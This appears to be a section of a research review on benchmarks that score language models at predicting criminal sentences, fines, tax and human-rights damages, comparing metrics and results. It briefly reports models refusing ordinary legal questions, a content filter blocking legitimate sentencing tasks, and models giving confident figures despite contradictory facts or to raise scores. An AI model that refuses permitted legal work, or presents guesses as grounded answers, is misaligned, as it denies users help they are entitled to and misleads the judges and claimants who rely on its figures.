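Dividing by such a large number also pushes scores toward the top of the scale. If the courts in five cases imposed 3, 6, 12, 36 and 60 months, a program that always answered "12 months" would score 78, 88, 100, 81 and 71, an average of about 84. LawBench has a different mix of sentences, so this average is not a baseline for the benchmark. But it shows why a score in the low eighties means little until someone has scored a constant guess on the same cases.

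CAIL2018's stepped scale gives much lower scores for the same errors. A model that missed every term by a distance of 0.97 would score 82 on LawBench's scale and 20 on CAIL2018's. The best team in the 2018 competition scored 77.70 on CAIL2018's scale, so GPT-4's 82 on LawBench is not evidence that it did better than that team.

### The same twelve months under each metric

The next table scores two predictions that are each a year too long, using natural logarithms where the metric needs them.

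| Metric | 24 months predicted, 12 imposed | 132 months predicted, 120 imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute error | 12 months | 12 months |
| Normalized value similarity | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CAIL2018 step score | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| LawBench log score | 87.8 | 98.2 |

The mean and median absolute errors over these two cases are both 12 months. The ratio-based metrics all score the second prediction higher, but they differ in how much they penalize the first. Predicting two years for a one-year sentence loses 12 points out of 100 on LawBench's scale and half the marks under value similarity.

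A ratio suits sentences because they scale with the seriousness of the crime, and it keeps a few long sentences from dominating the average. But the second defendant would also spend an additional year in prison, and that prediction gets full marks under the CAIL2018 score. Reporting the error in months alongside a ratio-based score shows readers both the absolute and the relative error.

Extraction errors affect all of these scores. If a court imposed 42 months and the model correctly answers "three years and six months", but the program extracts only the 6, LawBench's formula gives 66 instead of 100. Value similarity is 0.14, and the absolute error is 36 months.

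### The order of cases and awards of zero

A model can get every figure wrong and still tell serious cases from minor ones. Rank correlation measures this. For Spearman's version, a researcher ranks the cases once by the courts' figures and once by the model's, and takes the difference r between the two ranks of each case. Without ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (r₁² + r₂² + … + r_N²) / (N × (N² − 1))

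Rank correlation is 1 when the predicted and actual figures fall in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and close to 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Suppose courts imposed 6, 12, 24 and 60 months, and a model predicted 12, 24, 48 and 120. Its rank correlation would be 1, though it doubled every sentence and missed by 25.5 months on average. This error would be easy to correct by halving each answer, but the rank correlation alone would not reveal it.

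Scoring damages is also difficult when the court awards nothing. Value similarity then gives zero to any positive prediction, so €1 and €1 million score the same. If the prediction is also zero, the formula divides by zero, and researchers have to set the score by hand. Mean absolute error, by contrast, can penalize wrongly predicted awards too little. In the example with ten awards, predicting €1,000 for each of the three claimants who should have received nothing adds only €300 to the average error, although the model was wrong three times about the basic question of whether to award anything.

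A separate yes-or-no score handles this better. Suppose a model predicts zero for four of the ten claimants and is right about two of them. Its precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and its recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.57. A separate score can then measure errors in the amount, using only the cases in which the court awarded something.

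ChJGBench scores payments only in cases where the real judgment includes one, and fines only for defendants whom the court fined. A model loses no points on the fine score for fining someone the court did not fine. In civil cases, a separate score covers whether the court upheld, partly upheld or rejected the claims, which should catch many awards that the model invented.

### Answers without a figure

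LawBench counts an abstention when the program can't extract an answer, either because the model refused to answer a legal question or because it didn't follow the instructions. On one of the prison-term tasks, much of Ziya-LLaMA-13B's output was blank, and ChatLaw-33B, a Chinese legal model, produced a lot of irrelevant text. An answer to the wrong question doesn't count as an abstention if it contains a number. For example, when asked for the crime amount, ChatGLM2-6B acted as a judge and imposed a fine.

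LawBench gives an abstention zero points on prison terms and reports the abstention rate separately. Readers need this rate to interpret the score. If a model abstains in 10% of cases and scores 91 on the rest, its overall score is 82. Its answers are off by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 2.6 for a model that answers every case and scores 82. LawBench also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length could reach the limit before giving its figure.

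Mean absolute error is not defined for a missing answer, and leaving such cases out favors a model that skips the hard ones. Suppose two models both miss by 4 months on average in 60 easy cases. One refuses 40 hard cases, while the other answers them and misses by 20 months on average. If the study drops the refusals, the first model has a mean absolute error of 4 months and the second has one of 10.4, although they did equally well on the cases both answered. Comparing the models only on those cases would avoid this.

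Scoring a refusal as zero encourages models to guess. Under LawBench's formula, almost any number scores higher than a refusal, so a model that cannot estimate the right sentence can raise its score by answering "12 months". In a real court, a refusal would leave the decision to the judge, but the judge might not notice that a confident figure was only a guess.

### Life and death sentences in months

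LawBench removes cases in which the court imposed a life or death sentence, neither of which has a fixed length. This keeps the scale simple but leaves out the most serious cases, and a model can still answer with a life or death sentence in the remaining ones. LawBench counts "life imprisonment" as an abstention, so it scores a far too harsh sentence the same as no answer.

ChJGBench keeps these cases and treats the two punishments as categories. A model gets 1 for naming the right one and 0 for anything else. If the court imposed life, predictions of 25 years and one month both score 0. This method avoids converting the punishments into an invented number of months, but the score doesn't reflect how far off a wrong prediction is.

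The alternative is to convert both punishments to months, for instance 400 for life and 600 for death. All the formulas then work, but the researchers' choice of numbers determines the gaps between the punishments. With these values, predicting 25 years, or 300 months, when the court imposed life scores 0.75 on value similarity. Predicting death when the court imposed life scores 0.67 on value similarity and about 92 out of 100 on LawBench's scale, which is higher than the 87.8 for predicting two years when the court imposed one. If the wrong death sentence were the only error in 100 cases, the mean absolute error would be only two months.

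## Prison terms and fines compared with past judgments

Researchers most often test a model's sentencing by giving it the facts of a decided case and comparing its figure with the court's. Most published tests of this kind use Chinese judgments. LawBench is old, but its results are a useful starting point because later studies still use its cases or scoring scale.

### GPT-4 on LawBench in 2023

Fei and colleagues drew 500 cases at random from CAIL2018 for each of two prison-term tasks. In both, the model received the facts, the charge and the number of the article the court had applied, and only had to give the term. In the second, it also received the text of the article. GPT-4 scored 82.62 without the text and 81.91 with it. ChatGPT, OpenAI's weaker model of the time, scored 78.75 and 76.84.

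GPT-4 gave the right crime amount in 77.6% of cases, ChatGPT in 61.2%, and Qwen-Chat, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, in 42.0%. An answer counted as right if any number in it matched the correct amount. On prison terms, without the article's text, Qwen-Chat scored 76.74, six points behind GPT-4, which scored highest. The comparison is loose because the two tasks use different cases and many crimes involve no money, but Qwen-Chat's result fits the earlier point that a high score is easy to reach on LawBench's scale.

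### Why the article's text did not help

Fei and colleagues conclude that most models could not properly use the article. GPT-4's result is weak evidence for this, because it lost only 0.7 points with the article in the prompt, which could be chance in a sample of 500. ChatGPT lost 1.9 points, and 3.4 when the prompt also contained a worked example. But InternLM-Chat, another small Chinese model, gained 4 points.

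A simpler explanation is that the text of the article added little information. The model already had the charge and the article number, and the common articles of the criminal code had probably appeared many times in its training data. The text also doesn't define the boundaries between sentencing ranges.

In two fraud cases under the same article, the man who took more money got the shorter prison term. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models can draft whole judgments, includes a Beijing case in which a man took 81,000 yuan by promising medical help for the victim's father. The court sentenced him to one year and two months in prison and fined him 20,000 yuan. In the Hunan case that Chen, Li and colleagues describe, Deng took 50,000 yuan and got three years. The most likely reason for the difference is that 81,000 yuan fell below Beijing's threshold for a "huge"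 amount, while 50,000 yuan met Hunan's.

The test's set-up may have contributed a little. Fei and colleagues cut off prompts after 2,048 tokens, and the article's text came last, so the cutoff could remove it in a long case. This probably affected few cases, since *JPO* had to shorten only 1.3% of the LawBench cases it used under the same limit.

### ChJGBench in November 2026

Hu, Kong and colleagues built ChJGBench from 3,462 judgments that Chinese courts issued between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 1,650 are civil, 1,022 are criminal and 790 are administrative (suits against government bodies). Each model received the opening of the judgment, a summary of the charges or claims, and the court's findings of fact. It had to write the court's reasoning and ruling. Every prompt included the same three worked examples, and the researchers ran each model three times.

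The benchmark deliberately includes more cases from rare categories than a random sample would. If one charge accounted for 90% of a year's criminal cases and another for 10%, the sampling formula would draw about 20% of the sample from the rarer charge. This covers unusual crimes better, but the benchmark's averages do not describe the error to expect in an ordinary court's workload, where a few common charges make up most cases.

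The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for charges and for each kind of number. The charge score is F1, and the others are normalized value similarity, with life and death sentences scored as right or wrong.

| Model | Year | Charge | Penalty length | Fine | Civil payments | Administrative payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 0.974 | 0.786 | 0.611 | 0.758 | 0.441 |
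| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 0.972 | 0.760 | 0.594 | 0.734 | 0.311 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 0.974 | 0.750 | 0.577 | 0.747 | 0.368 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.973 | 0.748 | 0.574 | 0.747 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0.970 | 0.740 | 0.562 | 0.756 | 0.222 |
| LegalOne | 2026 | 0.973 | 0.731 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.351 |
| Grok-4 | 2025 | 0.977 | 0.724 | 0.502 | 0.711 | 0.307 |
| WisdomInterrogatory | 2023 | 0.468 | 0.604 | 0.134 | 0.245 | 0.037 |
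| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 0.960 | 0.602 | 0.476 | 0.617 | 0.227 |

Eight of the nine models identify the crime almost perfectly, but none is nearly as accurate on any of the numbers. If Gemini 3 Pro missed every prison term by the same ratio, its score of 0.786 would correspond to answering about 9.5 or 15 months when the court imposed 12. On the same assumption, its score of 0.611 on fines would correspond to answering about 12,200 or 32,700 yuan when the court imposed 20,000. In practice the errors vary, and some of the lost marks come from answers that give no figure, which score zero.

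LegalOne and WisdomInterrogatory are specialist legal models. LegalOne has only 8 billion parameters, but it scores better than the 405-billion-parameter Llama on every measure in the table and performs about as well as the large commercial models on criminal cases. WisdomInterrogatory is older and often fails even to name the charge.

The scores hardly changed across the three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.004 for penalty length. This rules out randomness in the models' word choice as the reason for Gemini's lead, but all three runs used the same cases, and the ranking could differ on another thousand.

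### Why a model can name the crime and miss the fine

One reason charges are easier to predict than fines is that the charge is often already in the prompt. The summary that opens a Chinese criminal judgment states what the prosecutor accused the defendant of, so a model that repeats it is right whenever the court convicted as charged. The findings of fact can also reveal the charge. In the Beijing case in *JuDGE*, they state that the defendant "defrauded" the victim of 81,000 yuan, which gives both the crime and the amount, but they contain no basis for deriving the fine of 20,000 yuan.

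The law also allows a wide range of fines. For theft, the 2013 interpretation that lets provinces set their own thresholds allows a fine from 1,000 yuan to twice the value of the stolen goods. In the earlier example of thefts worth 30,200 yuan, the fine could be between 1,000 and 60,400 yuan. The largest fine would be about sixty times the smallest, while the longest prison term would be a little over three times the shortest. Judges may also consider what the defendant can afford, which an account of the crime seldom covers.

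The other criminal scores in ChJGBench help explain the errors in prison terms. Most of the models score 0.96 to 0.97 on whether a defendant has any mitigating circumstance, such as a confession or repayment, but this yes-or-no question doesn't test whether they can estimate how much the court reduced the sentence. The models are much worse at deciding whether the defendant is a recidivist, a status that can lengthen the sentence and rule out some forms of leniency. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 0.753, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.717.

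*JPO* trained a small model specifically for criminal judgments and found a similar pattern in its remaining errors. In 25.3% of them, the charge was right but the sentence was in the wrong band. Another 16.7% involved incomplete reasoning about aggravating or mitigating factors.

### Payments in civil and administrative cases

Models score better on civil payments than on fines, probably because one side has usually named a figure. If a lender sues for an unpaid 100,000 yuan and the court upholds the claim in full, a model can get a perfect score by repeating the amount in the summary of claims. When the court upholds only part of a claim, the model has to work out which part. ChJGBench averages both kinds of case together, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.758 does not measure how well it calculates.

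In an administrative case, the model must first decide whether the government body acted unlawfully and whether money is the right remedy. If it would annul the decision but award nothing, it scores zero on any payment the court ordered. DeepSeek-R1 scored within 0.002 of the best model on civil payments but only half as high as Gemini 3 Pro on administrative ones. It was nearly as good as Gemini at predicting whether the court would uphold an administrative claim (0.841 against 0.852), so its weakness seems to be in predicting payments. Its low average could come from wrong amounts or missing ones, and scoring the two separately would show which.

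### Newer judgments and newer models

*JPO* tests models on more recent cases, using 20,396 Chinese judgments from 2024 to 2026. Each judgment has a single defendant, and the median sentence is 7 months. The researchers gave the facts to four general-purpose models without training them for the task. Charge scores were again high, between 0.891 and 0.911. Sentence scores were 0.512 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.504 for Qwen3-32B, 0.493 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.489 for GPT-5.2.

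These scores look much worse than ChJGBench's because *JPO*'s formula is harsher. A prediction that misses the court's term by 23%, or about a month and a half on a seven-month sentence, scores 0.5 under *JPO*'s formula and about 0.8 under ChJGBench's. The errors in the two studies are therefore fairly similar in size, although the studies used different cases and mostly different models.

A companion study by Hu, Xiao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from late 2025, on ChJGBench. The model scored 0.691 on penalty length, 0.556 on fines and 0.722 on civil payments. In the main study, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.748, 0.574 and 0.747. These results should be comparable, because the models that appear in both studies got almost the same scores in each. GPT-5.4 is clearly better on prison terms but gained less than 0.02 on fines.

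Scores for penalty length barely depend on model size. Qwen3-8B, with no legal training, scored 0.727 in the companion study, slightly above Grok-4. Since models of such different strength score so similarly, the cases themselves may partly limit the scores. The prompt may lack something the judge knew, or another judge might have chosen a different term. Nobody has measured the highest score a perfectly informed lawyer could reach on ChJGBench, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.786 and 1 a better model could close. GPT-5.4 is the newest general-purpose model in these tests, which don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

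### Sentences in Taiwan

In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested models on Taiwanese law, which is separate from the law of mainland China. They collected 14,325 criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024 and set aside 535 for testing, five for each of 107 types of offence. The models had to write the ruling from the facts, and the researchers scored each type of punishment separately. The table shows how often some of the models came close to the court.

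| Model | Prison term within 3 months | Detention within 7 days | Probation within 1 year | Fine within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40.4% | 5.7% | 21.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4% | 12.9% | 21.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 0% | 27.4% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 56.8% | 10.3% | 60.4% | 10.2% |

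Fines are again harder to predict than prison terms, even with a generous margin. If the court imposed NT$100,000, any answer from 50,000 to 150,000 counts as correct, yet GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never came within that margin. Chen, Yeh and colleagues attribute such results to a poor grasp of Taiwan's system of punishments. These two strong models may also have scored zero because they chose prison or detention where the court chose a fine. The sample is probably small too, since the published percentages would fit 13, 5 and 2 correct answers out of 49.

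The probation column supports the same conclusion. Probation in Taiwan lasts from two to five years, so a program that always answered "three years" would be within a year of the court's term unless the court chose more than four years. Poor estimates of length could therefore hardly explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's 14.6%. More likely, it seldom granted probation at all, which matters far more to a defendant than whether probation lasts two years or three.

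Chen, Yeh and colleagues used LawBench's scale to score predicted prison terms in Taiwanese cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the equivalent of 90.7. That corresponds to being off by a factor of about 1.65 on average. GPT-4 scored 82.62 on LawBench's Chinese cases, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.5. Because the cases differ, better models may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 83.4 on the Taiwanese cases, close to GPT-4's score on the Chinese ones.

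A model could come close to the court's figure without finding the right law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within three months of the court's prison term in half of the prison cases, but only 5.7% of its statute citations were correct, and 24.1% were to provisions that do not exist.

### Offence levels in the United States

The closest comparable test outside the Chinese-speaking world is by Soni and colleagues, who had GPT-5 calculate the offence level in 200 US federal cases. The levels in these cases range from 2 to 43, with a median of 21. The offence level only partly determines the sentence, because the sentencing range also depends on the defendant's criminal history and the judge can choose a term outside that range.

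The four set-ups differed in how GPT-5 could consult the manuals. It found the exact level in 7.5% of cases with a single search and in 11% with repeated searches. Browsing the manuals section by section gave the highest rate of the four, the 15.5% mentioned earlier, but also the largest average error, at 3.0 levels.

In the fourth set-up, several copies of GPT-5 each handled one stage of the calculation. The average error fell to 2.3 levels, and the exact-match rate was 14.5%. However, 35 of the 200 cases ended without an answer because the text of the criminal statutes triggered the provider's content filter. If the average error excludes those cases, it makes this set-up look better than it was. If the 14.5% counts them as misses, the set-up was exactly right in about 18% of the cases it finished.

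These results look far worse than the Chinese ones, mainly because Soni and colleagues require an exact answer, which they can do because the guidelines are meant to produce one number. Chinese and Taiwanese courts have no such number to find, so a model can do well there by estimating what similar cases usually get.

### Memorised judgments

Courts publish their judgments, and developers train models on public text, so a model's training data may include the answer to a test case. Llama-Taiwan-8B, a small model trained on Taiwanese text, got only 44.9% of multiple-choice law questions right, against 76.7% for GPT-5, and did worst of all the models on essay questions. Yet it beat GPT-5 on prison terms, detention, probation and fines. Chen, Yeh and colleagues infer that its training data contained many court judgments and that it reproduced sentences from memory instead of reasoning about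 the law.

"Memory" could mean that the model stored particular judgments, including some in the test, in which case its score doesn't show how well it would handle new cases. It could also mean that the model learned from thousands of judgments that a certain offence usually brings six months. This knowledge would carry over to new cases, and experienced judges rely on something similar. The results fit both explanations. Comparing results for judgments issued before and after the model's training ended would help distinguish them. Chen, Yeh and colleagues compared results by year only for the multiple-choice questions, where models did about as well on the 2024 exams as on earlier ones. They call leaked data an unavoidable concern for the judgments.

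The models may also have seen the Chinese test cases in training. LawBench uses cases from CAIL2018, which had been public for five years when Fei and colleagues tested GPT-4. Fei and colleagues suspected that test data had leaked in another part of LawBench, where one legal model scored 97.59 and no other model reached 65. Hu, Kong and colleagues removed duplicate documents from ChJGBench but could not find out what data the commercial models had been trained on.

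Models probably don't simply recall most of these cases. A model that had memorised a judgment word for word could reproduce the fine as well as the charge, but the best score on fines is 0.611. If memorisation explained most of the scores, they should also be higher on older cases. In *JPO*, however, all four general-purpose models did better on judgments from 2024 to 2026 than on the much older ones in CAIL2018. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 0.512 on the recent cases and 0.481 on the old ones. The old cases may be harder for other reasons, since some have much longer descriptions, and some of the recent judgments could also have been in the training data. Memorisation could therefore still raise the scores somewhat.

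### What the prompt contains and leaves out

LawBench and *JPO* give the model only the facts section of the judgment, whereas a judge has the whole file and has usually seen the defendant. Chinese judgments usually list earlier convictions in the paragraph that introduces the defendant, so the facts section alone may not show that the defendant is a repeat offender. ChJGBench includes that paragraph, which makes its test fairer, but it still omits any grounds for leniency that appear only in the court's reasoning.

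Some Chinese judgments record the sentence the prosecutor requested. If the prompt includes this request in the summary of charges, a model can score well by repeating it, just as it can repeat the amount claimed in a civil case. Researchers could measure the effect by removing these requests and rerunning the test.

The US cases do not depend on a judge's account, but hindsight still affects them because Soni and colleagues started from the level in the sentencing memorandum and kept only cases whose facts supported it. On average, a case has 65 facts drawn from three documents. In practice, a probation officer or lawyer would have to decide which facts matter before anyone had proposed a level.

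The Chinese and Taiwanese tests still compare a model's answer with the sentence that one court chose. Su and colleagues took the unusual precaution of having two annotators from law schools review each judgment for *JuDGE*. The annotators checked, among other things, whether the sentence was reasonable, and the dataset kept only judgments that both approved. This removes some outliers, but a model that answered eighteen months for the Beijing fraud, instead of the court's fourteen, would still lose marks.

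## Damages: amounts fixed by formula and amounts left to discretion

Language models are now fairly good at calculating an amount from a written formula, as long as they can work through the steps before answering. But in the largest recent test on awards for suffering, the best prompted model did barely better than guessing the same amount in every case.

### Severance, injury and traffic claims in LexNum

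*Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* presents LexNum, a Chinese test with 743 test questions: 450 on severance pay, 194 on work injuries and 99 on traffic accidents. GPT-4o extracted the questions and answers from real case documents, and reviewers with legal training corrected them. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

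| Model | Severance | Work injury | Traffic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HanFei (legal model) | 7.56 | 1.55 | 8.08 | 5.73 |
| DISC-LawLLM (legal model) | 12.44 | 2.58 | 18.18 | 11.07 |
| Tailing (legal model) | 18.89 | 10.31 | 15.15 | 14.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.00 | 59.28 | 51.52 | 56.93 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 73.33 | 79.90 | 59.60 | 70.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.67 | 81.96 | 63.64 | 73.42 |

Tailing was the best of seven models trained specially on legal text. This training evidently did not teach them to calculate, and it may have weakened any ability they had. A general-purpose model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 60.65% after training on this kind of problem.

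Some of the legal models' mistakes are plain arithmetic. In one work-injury case, the worker was due three months' pay at 7,076 yuan a month, which is 21,228 yuan. HanFei gave 24,792 yuan, then added another item of 35,280 yuan and got 48,984, although the two figures add up to 60,072. If the other item was right, the correct total was 56,508 yuan, so HanFei's award was 7,524 yuan too low even though its first mistake had pushed the amount up. DISC-LawLLM came much closer on the three months' pay, at 21,220 yuan, but exact-match scoring gives no credit for being close.

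### A correct sum of the wrong items

A model can easily get other LexNum questions wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. One concerns compulsory insurance, which pays at most 10,000 yuan for medical expenses and allowances. If those items came to 14,000 yuan, a model that answered with the total would be wrong. Another question is about the benefits for a death at work but excludes the funeral allowance, so a model that includes it gets the wrong answer. In severance cases, the model has to use the number of months of pay the law grants and apply the legal cap on the amount.

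*LegalReasoner* (2025) classifies mistakes like these as errors of compensation scope, a category that covers using the wrong method, overlooking an item or exceeding a legal limit. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator would have caught HanFei's multiplication error but not the problem with the 14,000 yuan.

A single answer can contain both kinds of mistake. In a LexNum traffic case, the driver bore 70% of the responsibility for a loss of 5,275.6 yuan and therefore owed 3,692.92 yuan. One of the legal models added the other party's 30% to the driver's share and got both multiplications slightly wrong. Its answer was 5,285.7 yuan, more than the entire loss.

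LexNum's scores don't separate legal mistakes from arithmetic ones. However, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ both did much worse on traffic cases than on work injury cases. Traffic cases require a model to divide responsibility and apply insurance limits, but the arithmetic is no harder, so most of the extra errors are probably legal.

*LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap between adding amounts and identifying which amounts to add. Models estimated total damages from the facts and claims of 1,000 Chinese tort cases (civil wrongs such as negligent injury). GPT-4o graded the estimates, allowing small deviations. Without special guidance, the models scored between 13.5 and 22.6 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 21.25 to 37.80 when the prompt set out the legal steps.

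Qwen3-8B scored 22.35 on these damages and 91.4 on LawBench's crime-amount task. LawBench's lenient grading may account for a little of that difference, but a model that can add up thefts can also add up losses. In a tort case, it first has to decide which losses the law recognises and how much of each to allow. Some of the totals also include compensation for emotional distress, which has no formula and therefore requires discretion.

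### Income tax as a test of newer models

The models in the LexNum table date from 2023 to early 2025. Researchers have tested newer ones mainly on US income tax, another amount fixed by formula. These tests often take their cases from SARA, a dataset built on nine sections of the federal tax code. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) explains that SARA's creators edited the sections to remove ambiguity and translated every rule and case into a logic programming language. A program can therefore calculate the right answer to each question.

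Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, gave models the statutes and a SARA case and accepted only the exact amount of tax. GPT-4o got 10% of the cases right, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) got 42%, GPT-5.1 (November 2025) got 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) got 81%.

SARA has been public since 2020, so the newer models may have seen the answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues checked by asking models to pick the original wording of a SARA case from a set of close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. The researchers then changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30% and recalculated the tax. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, and to 66% when they also changed the figures in the tax rules. GPT-5's accuracy fell less, from 80% to 76% and then 74%. The models can do most of these calculations on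 new facts, but their scores on the original cases are somewhat too high.

Accuracy depends even more on how much a model reasons before it answers. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six models on 91 SARA cases and allowed them to return only a single number. The four models that reason internally before answering came within 1% of the correct tax in 81–90% of cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered directly under the default settings, did so in only 6.6% and 4.4% of cases. Yet GPT-5.2 got 73% of SARA cases exactly right in Kordjamshidi and colleagues' test, where it reasoned first. A developer who connects a model to a claims form and asks for only the figure could therefore get mostly wrong answers from a model that would usually be right if it reasoned first.

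A model that calculates accurately can also give a figure when the facts contradict each other. Sadowski and Chudziak added contradictions to some cases, such as a couple filing their taxes both jointly and separately. The instructions allowed the models to give no answer, but the four accurate models returned the figure for the original case 63–76% of the time. In a real claim, the reader would see that figure with no sign that the documents disagree.

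### Complete tax returns

A full tax return requires a longer chain of calculations. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple US returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the checked lines right, but only 32% of its returns were correct throughout. An error in one line often makes the lines that depend on it wrong too.

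Many of the errors were small. For a single parent with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 used the tax brackets to calculate 10% of the first $16,550 plus 12% of the remaining $9,450, or $2,789. The arithmetic is right, but below $100,000 the tax authority requires taxpayers to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. The table lists a single tax for all incomes between $26,000 and $26,050, calculated on the midpoint, $26,025. If errors of up to $5 per line are allowed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct returns rises to 52%.

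Other mistakes came from using the wrong legal constant. Gemini 2.5 Flash divided a household's income by a poverty line of $15,060 where the form required $14,580. The division was correct, but the error carried over into later lines.

Results from 2026 are much better. In DAPLab's *TaxBench*, a Columbia University test for the 2025 tax year, a model has to fill in a return and ask a simulated taxpayer for any facts it lacks. DAPLab reports that Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome in 81.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most reliable on the details, but it correctly completed every field that accountants had marked as important in only 64.0% of cases, so more than a third of its returns had at least one significant error.

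Vals AI's *tax agent bench* (2026) also ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first, at 77.64% on 193 private tasks. A language model grades each answer against a list of requirements and gives partial credit, so this percentage isn't the share of tasks with a correct figure.

### How ECtHR-NPD tests awards for suffering

Researchers were predicting discretionary awards before chatbots existed. Pu and colleagues mention work by Conrad and Al-Kofahi (2017) on the value of US jury verdicts and by Hsieh, Chen and Sun (2021) on mental suffering after fatal car accidents in Taiwan. Dal Pont and colleagues (2023) predicted what Brazilian courts would award airline passengers for non-material harm. The claims and evidence in these studies differ too much for a meaningful comparison of their error rates.

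Pu and colleagues' benchmark, ECtHR-NPD, dates from September 2026 and covers 14,575 judgments in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. A model has to predict the total non-pecuniary award in each case, in euros, from the court's account of the facts, the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the state violated, and details such as the year, the country and its economic output.

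The researchers withhold every part of the judgment that discusses money: what the applicants claimed, how the government responded, why the Court chose its award, and the final order to pay. Otherwise, a model could copy the award or use the claim as a ceiling.

The 10,217 oldest judgments, up to July 2019, are for training, the next 1,461 for choosing between versions of a system, and the latest 2,897, from December 2021 to March 2026, for the final test. This split keeps later awards out of the training data for systems the researchers trained themselves, but it can't do so for a commercial model such as GPT-5.4, whose developer may have trained it on some of the test judgments.

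The table gives errors in euros. The score for zero awards is F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error | F1 for zero awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always €3,200, the training median | 11,006 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Always zero | 11,713 | 3,400 | 0.495 |
| CatBoost | 9,881 | 2,315 | 0.190 |
| ModernBERT with case features | 10,074 | 2,999 | 0.067 |
| Median award in similar cases | 10,177 | 3,150 | 0.425 |
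| Qwen3.5-9B, step by step | 10,782 | 4,500 | 0.255 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 16,266 | 5,000 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 25,438 | 4,800 | 0.006 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 agent | 16,571 | 5,000 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus agent | 18,220 | 5,500 | 0.002 |

CatBoost, which is not a language model, builds a long series of small decision trees from features such as the number of applicants and the violated articles, with each tree correcting the earlier trees' errors. ModernBERT is a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to output an amount directly instead of writing it as text. The similar-case method finds earlier judgments with related facts and takes their median award.

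CatBoost's lead over the constant guess is small, at 10%, but statistically reliable. Qwen3.5-9B's lead of €224 could easily be due to chance. Pu and colleagues ran most of the prompted models only once, so small differences between those models' scores mean little.

### Half the error comes from 4% of the cases

The mean errors look alike partly because a few huge awards dominate them. The next table splits the mean absolute error by the size of the Court's award.

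| Court's award | Test cases | CatBoost | Qwen3.5-9B, step by step | MiniMax-M2.7 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 953 | 3,089 | 6,597 | 21,977 |
| Up to €10,000 | 1,333 | 2,401 | 3,713 | 6,345 |
| €10,000 to €50,000 | 493 | 15,486 | 13,404 | 13,121 |
| Over €50,000 | 118 | 125,816 | 113,482 | 102,854 |

The 118 awards over €50,000 are 4% of the test cases, but they account for 52% of CatBoost's total error. Only 352 of the training cases had awards that high. The language models, which had no training on these awards, came somewhat closer but still missed by more than €100,000 on average.

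CatBoost does better on median error, where its €2,315 is 28% lower than the constant guess's error. All the prompted models in the table do worse than the constant guess on this measure.

### Awards of nothing

The Court awarded nothing in a third of the test cases, and the prompted models seldom predicted this. The MiniMax agent predicted an average award of €21,977 in these cases, which is also its average error because the correct answer was zero. These cases account for 93% of the gap between its overall error and CatBoost's. The agent was more accurate than CatBoost on awards above €10,000.

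The facts of a case often don't show why an applicant gets no money. In 58% of the zero-award cases across the whole dataset, the reason was that the Court considered the finding of a violation sufficient in itself. In another 36%, the applicant had not claimed for this kind of harm. Most of the rest involved claims that were late, defective or unsupported. A victim of serious ill-treatment whose lawyer missed a deadline may receive nothing, but a model given only the facts of the ill-treatment will predict a large sum.

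A system that can't tell which awards will be zero can still lower all its predictions to allow for them. CatBoost probably did this, because 22% of the awards in its training data were zero. The prompted models seem to have treated almost every violation as deserving compensation, which lowers their score on the zeros but helps when the Court does award something. GPT-5.4, reasoning step by step, came within 50% of the Court's figure in at least half of the positive awards, while CatBoost did so in at most a quarter.

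### Larger models and agents

Among the Qwen models that reasoned step by step, the mean error rose with size, from €10,782 for the 9-billion-parameter version to €12,905 for the 27-billion one and €19,080 for Qwen3.5-Plus. However, Qwen3.5-Plus was better than the smallest version at ranking cases by award, with a rank correlation of 0.29 with the Court's awards, compared with 0.18. CatBoost reached 0.53. The larger models' errors came more from the amounts they assigned to serious cases than from how they ranked cases.

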